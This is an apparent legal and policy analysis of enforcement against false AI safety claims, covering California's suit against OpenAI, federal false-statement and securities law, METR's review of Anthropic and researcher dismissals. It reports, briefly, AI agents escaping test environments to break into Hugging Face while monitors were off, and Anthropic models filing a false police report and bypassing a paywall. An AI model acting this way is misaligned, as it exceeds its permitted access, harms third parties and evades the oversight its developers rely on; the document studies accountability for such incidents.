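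The state's case may be strongest on monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. The company could have checked this at any time, unlike an undiscovered software flaw. If it told the public that it monitored its models but did not mention this exception, the statement could be misleading even though monitors were running elsewhere.

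The state's account of how OpenAI learned of the attack is less exact. In OpenAI's published timeline, its staff found Hugging Face credentials before Hugging Face helped confirm the connection. This correction doesn't help the company much, because the attack was over by then.

An assurance OpenAI gave in 2025 that its test environments were secure may have been reasonable at the time, but the same assurance would be much harder to defend in June 2026, after some staff had seen the first warning signs. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI knew a statement was false, but a judge can consider wilfulness when setting the penalty.

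### What the state is asking for

The state wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from continuing the alleged practices and a court order to abate the nuisance. Stanciuc reports that it also seeks disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from unlawful conduct. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports a request to restore money that people and organisations lost.

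The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and up to 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. The California Attorney General's complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*, describes these penalties as mandatory "for each act of unfair competition". A judge can lower the amount per violation but cannot waive the penalty for a violation the state has proved.

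The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations, and the law does not define how to count them. If the court counted 40 misleading statements once each, the maximum would be $100,000 per defendant. If it counted every person who received a misleading message, the total could be far higher. When California won a case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the total from $344 million to $302 million in 2022.

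Johnson & Johnson sent its marketing to doctors and patients who were choosing a medical product, whereas many ChatGPT users have probably never read anything about how OpenAI isolates its test environments. A court might therefore be reluctant to count all of those users. It would also have to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and OpenAI's assets.

### Why not use SB 53?

The cover of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53, and Hetzscholdt's summary lists only two claims. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Lawyers therefore often use that law to enforce rules that have no penalty of their own. LawAI, a legal research group, expects this to happen with AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information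 about their training data.

SB 53 was poorly suited to the break-in itself. State officials had already decided that the incident did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, which made it difficult to accuse OpenAI of failing to file one. The law's main ban on misleading statements applies only to catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The state might have met that definition, since its complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But OpenAI would have contested the point, and suing under the Unfair Competition Law lets the state avoid that dispute.

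The older law also covers earlier conduct, since the attorney general can generally sue over unfair competition from the previous four years, while SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its remedies are broader too. SB 53's enforcement clause provides for civil penalties, but Bonta wanted a court to change how OpenAI runs its tests. He can also draw on decades of rulings about misleading business practices, whereas a suit under SB 53 might have become a test of whether the new law is constitutional.

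He gave up a much higher maximum penalty per violation. It would take 400 violations at $2,500 each to match a single $1 million penalty under SB 53. The difference may not matter much if a court counts a large number of violations, and the choice does not prevent him from suing under SB 53 later. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers would fit SB 53 better, since it concerns documents that law requires.

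### OpenAI's response

In a statement to CNBC quoted by Smalley, OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. It added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

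The advocacy groups' complaint gives some support for that last point, because it also describes incidents at Anthropic, whose models allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. If other developers had similar failures despite reasonable precautions, OpenAI could argue that its own precautions were reasonable too. But this would be a weak answer to the deception claim, because a company that promises constant oversight has to provide it, whatever its competitors do.

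OpenAI's disclosures may also hurt its defence. OpenAI acknowledged missed warning signs in its technical report, and the state can use this as evidence. Other developers may then publish less about embarrassing incidents, especially if they think officials will struggle to obtain what they leave out. A court could reduce the incentive to withhold information by giving OpenAI credit for its voluntary disclosures when setting a penalty.

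### Suits in other states

Florida had already sued OpenAI over safety claims, but that suit is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed it on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. He alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

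To get a faster result, Florida also asked the court for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). Other states have started investigations or filed related suits, according to Hetzscholdt.

Florida can gather evidence more easily than California. A user or a bereaved family may have a copy of the conversation in which ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, and a court can compare it with OpenAI's promises. Hugging Face's logs show what the agents did on its systems but not whether OpenAI was watching, so California needs OpenAI's own records to prove that part of its case.

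### Compulsion after a harm

By September, Bonta knew enough to demand records about particular dates, systems and decisions, because Hugging Face had described the attack, OpenAI had accepted responsibility, and outside researchers had studied the agents' behaviour. Even with this information and subpoenas, he says he received little that was not already public.

He already had the legal power to ask in June, but he did not yet know what to ask about. If he had demanded all of OpenAI's internal safety records, the company could easily have challenged the demand, and a small team would have struggled to read them all.

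A specialist inspecting OpenAI's tests before July could have checked two things that the assurances in the complaint cover, without suspecting an attack: whether monitors were running on a hacking test, and whether a model could get out of its test environment. The first check might have taken an afternoon. The second might not have revealed a problem, because the agents used previously unknown flaws that an inspector could also have missed. But even an inspector who found no flaw could have pointed out that nobody would notice if the agents escaped.

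Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeals court ruled in 2022. Unless the two sides settle, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved in the July attack long before a court reaches a final judgment.

A settlement or an injunction could provide some of the checks that SB 53 lacks. A judge could order OpenAI to keep monitors running during dangerous tests, report every escape to the state and let an independent expert inspect its test environments. The expert would have access that no California official had before the attack. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, so the state would have to sue other developers, or reach agreements with them, to get the same access.

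## US federal law on false statements to agencies, consumers and investors

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law specifically on false claims about AI safety. Prosecutors, regulators and investors therefore have to use general laws, and which law applies depends mainly on whom the developer was addressing. Lying to a federal agency can be a crime under section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code. Misleading customers can violate section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Misleading investors can violate securities law, where the sums at stake are much larger.

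| Law | Audience | State of mind to prove | Who can bring a case | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | The federal government | Knowing and wilful | Justice Department | Up to five years in prison; fines usually capped at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Customers | None | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order to stop; usually no fine for a first offence |
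| Rule 10b-5 | Investors | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors, and the Justice Department if wilful | Damages and civil penalties; up to 20 years in prison |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers of newly registered shares | None for the company | Investors | Damages based on the fall in the share price |

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a filter meant to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. In March its safety team makes 500 attempts to get past the filter, and all fail. Customers complain that the filter blocks harmless requests, so in April engineers loosen it and repeat the test. This time 40 attempts succeed. In May the developer releases the model with the loosened filter and announces, "We tested this safeguard and it held." That is true of the March test, but most readers will assume it describes the filter in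 the product.

### Lying to a federal agency

Section 1001 covers false statements in any matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath or answering a question. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the statement was false and material, and that the speaker knew it was false. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" also requires the speaker to have known that lying was unlawful. Careless errors are not crimes under this section, although they can lead to fines under the EU's AI Act.

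A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence an official decision, or is capable of influencing one, even if it doesn't actually do so. If government testers had already found the holes in the filter, a false assurance about it could still be material, because it could have persuaded them to test something else.

The agency most likely to receive such an assurance is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI cannot demand answers, but section 1001 may still cover false statements that developers volunteer to it. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the section covered unsolicited false reports by Larry Rodgers, who had telephoned the FBI to say that his wife had been kidnapped and told the Secret Service that she was plotting to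 kill the president. The Court held that section 1001 covers matters within an agency's official functions and excludes only those peripheral to its business.

Testing AI models is CAISI's official business, so false statements to it about those tests are almost certainly covered. A House bill described by ArcaMax would establish CAISI in statute and have it write voluntary standards, which would strengthen prosecutors' position on this point, though they probably don't need it. A developer's better argument is that CAISI approves nothing, so a false statement has no decision to influence. Prosecutors could answer that CAISI decides what to test and what to tell other agencies.

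Developers have a growing number of occasions to make statements to the federal government. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. A developer that submitted a model with a false description of its filter would risk prosecution under section 1001. The same description in a blog post would normally fall outside that section because it would not be part of a government matter.

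### Answers that are true but misleading

The developer's obvious defence is that its statement was literally true. The leading case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which concerned perjury, or lying under oath. In a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Switzerland for years. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because it was the questioner's job to notice that the answer was evasive and ask again.

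Several federal appeals courts have applied the same reasoning to section 1001. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that a related statute, on false statements to banks and their regulators, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 is slightly broader because it covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones. Prosecutors could argue that a deliberate half-truth is fraudulent, but that argument would be risky in a case about one ambiguous sentence.

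Prosecutors would do better to argue that the sentence is false. In an announcement of a new model, "this safeguard" naturally means the filter in that model, and that filter failed. A jury can use the context to decide what the speaker meant, but it must acquit the developer if it has a reasonable doubt.

CAISI's staff could prevent the problem by asking a more precise question, such as how many attempts succeeded in the latest test of the version on sale. A false answer to that would be much easier to prosecute.

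Section 1001 also forbids hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". But courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose the fact, and a developer that volunteers information to CAISI may have no such duty. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of David Safavian, an official who had asked for ethics advice about a trip with a lobbyist without giving the full background. The court held that asking for advice did not oblige him to disclose every relevant fact. A second jury later convicted him of making false statements and obstructing justice.

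Prosecutors would also have to find somebody who lied. If the person who wrote to CAISI never heard about the April test from the engineers who ran it, that person made an honest mistake. Courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew, but they are reluctant to do this for crimes that require intent. The Justice Department does not appear to have charged any AI developer under section 1001 over a safety claim.

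### Misleading customers

The FTC would have an easier case, because section 5 forbids "deceptive acts or practices" whatever the company intended. Under the policy statement the FTC has used since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their decisions. A literally true claim can still be deceptive if it creates a misleading overall impression.

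The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the claim refers to tests, the company must have the tests the claim implies. In the example, the developer has good test results for a filter it no longer uses and bad results for the one it sells, so it would struggle to defend the announcement. This would be true even if the person who wrote the announcement had never heard of the April results.

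Materiality could be harder to show. The FTC normally presumes that safety claims matter to customers, but it developed that presumption for products that might hurt the buyer. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care whether it helps hackers. A bank that builds the underlying model into its software has more reason to care, and the FTC can protect business customers too.

Section 5's weakness is that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can order the company to stop and can supervise it, typically for 20 years. Until 2021, the FTC often went to federal court for money to repay customers. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, holding that the provision the agency relied on allows only injunctions. The FTC can still pursue refunds by a slower route if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

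The FTC can seek fines when a company violates one of its orders. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, and violations can add up quickly. Facebook paid no fine under a privacy settlement finalised in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The FTC can also seek fines for a first offence if the company broke a specific FTC rule, or knew that the agency had condemned the same practice in an earlier contested case. Neither exception is likely to cover a new kind of claim about an AI safeguard.

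### The FTC's cases on AI

Payments in the FTC's AI cases can be small. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", paid $193,000 under an order that the agency finalised in February 2025. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The software company accessiBe paid $1 million that year over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities.

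The FTC has settled some cases about test results without a fine. In one, Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. The 2025 settlement required Workado to have evidence for future claims and to write to customers. In another, IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, had advertised that nobody could fool its system with a photograph. The FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this claim.

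The case that came closest to addressing a public safety claim was against Evolv, whose AI-based scanners are used to detect weapons at school and stadium entrances. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners detected weapons and distinguished them from harmless objects. At one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used to stab another student. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts but did not pay a fine.

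The FTC continued this work under the Trump administration. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, alleging that the company had misled buyers about how much they could earn with its sales software, and that some had lost as much as $250,000. But in December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a product, so it is weak evidence of whether the FTC would pursue a developer for lying about its own tests.

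### Misleading investors

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC enforces, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones, so it already applies when a developer raises money from venture capital funds or arranges for staff to sell their shares.

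Saying nothing at all is usually safe. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, even if the company had a duty to disclose. But the developer in the example chose to describe its testing, so an investor could argue that leaving out what happened in April made that description misleading.

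The investor would have to show that a reasonable investor would probably have considered the April result important. It might be important if the developer's largest customers insisted on a working filter or if regulators could force the model off the market. The investor would also have to prove that they relied on the statement and that the deception caused them a loss, neither of which the SEC has to prove. The SEC must show intent or recklessness under Rule 10b-5, but it can use section 17(a) of the Securities Act to punish some negligent statements made when selling securities.

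The main difficulty for private investors is proving what executives knew. Since 1995 they have had to start a case by setting out facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, and they normally cannot demand internal documents until a judge rules that those facts are sufficient. An investor who merely suspected that the filter had failed would probably lose before seeing the April results. These lawsuits therefore tend to follow a leak, a government investigation or a public failure.

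### Share offerings

The rules are stricter when a company sells shares to the public. It must first file a registration statement with the SEC, describing its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue if the document contained a materially false or misleading statement when it took effect. They don't have to prove intent to deceive, and they can usually sue even if they never read the document. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability if they made a reasonable investigation.

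If the developer repeated "we tested this safeguard and it held" in its registration statement, investors suing under Section 11 would have to show only that the sentence was misleading and material. They would not need an email between engineers, or any other evidence, to prove what the company knew. Section 11 would not cover the same sentence in a system card unless the company had made the card part of the registration statement.

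Damages under section 11 depend on how far the share price has fallen below what investors paid, up to the offering price. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of shares at $100 each, and they trade at $80 when investors sue. Investors could recover up to $8 billion, less any part of the fall that the company can show had other causes. Penalties under SB 53 are far smaller. But section 11 compensates people for losses on shares, so if a false safety claim never lowers the share price, investors can recover little, however dangerous the model is.

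### Cases on "AI washing"

The SEC and the Justice Department have brought several cases against companies that exaggerated their AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle SEC charges that they had not used AI as advertised. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had told investors that its AI removed the need for people to take orders at drive-through restaurants, although most orders needed human help. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because of the company's poor finances.

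Executives can face prison for misleading investors about AI. In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he had advertised the app as using AI to make purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

The case of Kubient, an advertising technology company, is closer to one of faked safety testing. Kubient told investors that it had successfully tested its AI fraud detector on customers' data. It had not run the detector on that data, and its chief executive, Paul Roberts, had staff produce fake reports. The company raised more than $33 million in two share offerings. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The SEC also sued the former finance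 chief and the former head of the board's audit committee, alleging that they failed to act after learning of the problem.

These cases were relatively easy to prove, because the AI did not do the work or the test never took place. Payroll records, for example, can show that people are processing orders by hand. The filter example would be harder to prosecute, because the test and its result were real and the dispute would be over what one word meant. None of these cases concerned the safety of an advanced general-purpose model.

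### What Anthropic's filing puts at risk

Anthropic's registration statement made a claim about AI risk subject to securities law. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for AI greatly accelerating research progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects that acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

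That explanation is partly an opinion, which courts treat differently from a fact. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), an investor can challenge an opinion in a registration statement if the company did not believe it, or if the company left out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading. If internal measurements had already shown that current models met the threshold, the distinction between expected and observed progress could mislead investors, even though the company had admitted meeting the threshold.

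Outside evidence gives some reason to question the filing, though it doesn't show that the filing is false. Five days earlier, METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, and judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Careful experts could disagree about whether a doubling meets the threshold, because that depends on the policy's wording and on how one measures progress.

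Anthropic's filings also contain claims that are easier to check. In October the company stated that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If its own records showed 60%, investors would have a simple case, provided the number mattered to them.

Companies have some statutory protection for their predictions, but not for those made in initial public offerings. Cautious wording can still help a company in court, but omitting a serious known risk is dangerous because SEC rules require a registration statement to describe the main risks of the investment.

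### Making developers answer

The federal government also has some power to make AI developers describe their tests. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of an offence. In January 2024 it used this power to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships in AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

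The FTC could use the same power to ask about safeguards against cyberattacks, and a knowingly false answer would violate section 1001. The FTC would have to frame the order as a study of business practices, and it has few specialists who could judge the answers. The process is also slow. The FTC's staff published their report on the 2024 orders a year later. A company that ignores an order faces a fine of only about $700 a day after a 30-day warning, although the government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

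For a time, developers had to report safety test results without being asked. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 53 later adopted. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. In the example, the Commerce Department could have demanded the April result.

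Commerce began collecting information in early 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Critics argued that a law meant to secure military supplies was a poor basis for routine AI regulation. No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. As long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, another president could restore the reports without new legislation, and a successor could end them just as quickly.

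### The Schatz–Warner bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026, would put such duties into statute. Targeted News Service carried Schatz's announcement, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described the bill's main provisions. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

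Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation would exceed SB 53's $1 million limit on the fifth day and reach about $91 million in a year.

Early access would let officials test the loosened filter themselves. The bill would also strengthen section 1001, because a developer with a legal duty to report an incident could no longer argue that it was free to say nothing. But the access requirement applies only when a release is planned, so it would not have covered the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

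Warner had proposed a narrower bill in July, the Secure AI Act. It would give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release but, as King & Spalding noted, it would not require government approval or make developers fix what the agency found.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. According to Roll Call, he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Schatz asked whether companies heading for enormous share offerings would regulate themselves. The same day, AI executives signed voluntary commitments with the president at the White House.

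Two days later Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Mills found that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by 8 October. The Senate had apparently not passed the bill by early December. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. If it lapses, its sponsors could introduce it again.

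Cruz told the Senate he was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This power would be the nearest American equivalent to the EU's Article 91. But in late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

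*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a separate bill from two Democrats and two Republicans, including Schatz, that would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies. Congress often treats a breach of such a law as a breach of an FTC rule. If it did so here, the FTC could fine a developer for its first offence.

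## Outside reviewers and employees who can expose a false safety claim

Outsiders can rarely expose a false safety claim without evidence from inside the developer, which they can get from reviewers the developer lets in or from its staff. In 2026 the non-profit METR compared what Anthropic had published about the speed of its AI research with what it had written privately, and judged that the public version understated the speed. That October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that partly concerned their contact with METR.

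### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's published risk reports discuss how much its AI models speed up its own research. Faster research gives safety staff and regulators less time to notice a dangerous capability before the next model arrives.

METR noted that the February 2026 report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. This evidence included internal tests of its models' research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey about how staff used the models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

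For the August report, Anthropic gave METR far more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

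The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) noted. METR was therefore checking Anthropic's claims mostly against Anthropic's own records, which is less than full verification but much more than reading a published report.

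### Twice as fast

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

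Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a result someone can grade. They relied partly on evidence they could not publish, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR also had to work out the cause of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

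### What the August report left out

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic believed its research was not yet moving twice as fast.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

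A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

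METR's verdict on the August report was milder. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings. But it cited its expectations for future models, so METR's work may not have prompted the change.

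### What an outsider could have found

Public evidence was enough to raise doubts about the August statement. In July, METR (2026) had used published figures to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working. If they used to spend half their time writing code and AI multiplied their code output by eight, a standard economic model implies that their overall output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI helps more with unimportant code than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, still above two.

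But an outsider could not tell whether the new code was as valuable as the old or merely longer. METR thought Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of this question. Also, researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily improve models twice as fast, because they may have to wait for a training run to finish.

Mowshowitz wrote that somebody looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace. Including internal models made that reading very hard to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

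An outsider might have shown that "not yet by a factor of 2" was probably wrong. But only somebody who had read both the private report and the published version could know that Anthropic had doubts it did not publish, and a lawyer trying to prove deception would need evidence of such doubts.

### Redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where they depended on the missing material, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

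Anthropic had more control over an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the August report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers can learn this only because Anthropic allowed publication, and the public may never hear of a review that a company vetoes.

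Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. On 27 November, the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full text. The 4 December reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), said that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not share the missing information, even though this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

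The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case against publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Commons committees have a formal power to demand documents but little means of forcing a foreign company to comply. California's attorney general is better placed, because he can serve an investigative subpoena and ask a court to enforce it.

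### Was the August statement unlawful?

METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic lied, because the public statement matched the company's central estimate. Anthropic thought that estimate was probably too high, if anything. The criticism is that it published the estimate without mentioning its doubts.

That would make a weak case under SB 53. California would first have to argue that the pace of research is part of how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. It would then have to overcome the law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The private report would help Anthropic claim that exemption, because it shows that the company tried to measure the acceleration and got a figure below two. A prosecution under section 1001 would be even weaker, since it would require a knowingly false statement in a federal matter.

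Investors would have a somewhat better argument, because an opinion can mislead them if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. They would need to link the August statement to a sale of shares and show that the difference between "less than two" and "perhaps more than two" mattered to them.

The EU's rules could fit best, but only if the Commission had formally asked Anthropic how much AI was accelerating its research. If the company had then sent back only the public sentence, the Commission could have tried to fine it for a negligently incomplete answer. Nothing suggests that the Commission asked before METR published its findings.

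### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff were useful only because the staff were willing to talk. At OpenAI, a dispute over contact with METR contributed to a public argument about whether staff can safely talk to METR.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

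The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher whose job includes working with METR could still send it something OpenAI had not approved. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what instructions they had, and how OpenAI had treated colleagues who did similar things, but none of this appears to be public.

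The dismissals could make outside reviews less informative even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with METR are allowed has good reason to say less. A developer that wants reviewers to get frank answers could give staff written permission to discuss certain subjects and let reviewers interview them without a manager present.

### Protection for whistleblowers in California

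SB 53 protects some insiders who report danger or wrongdoing. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to keep them quiet. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the report contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and pass reports to their directors.

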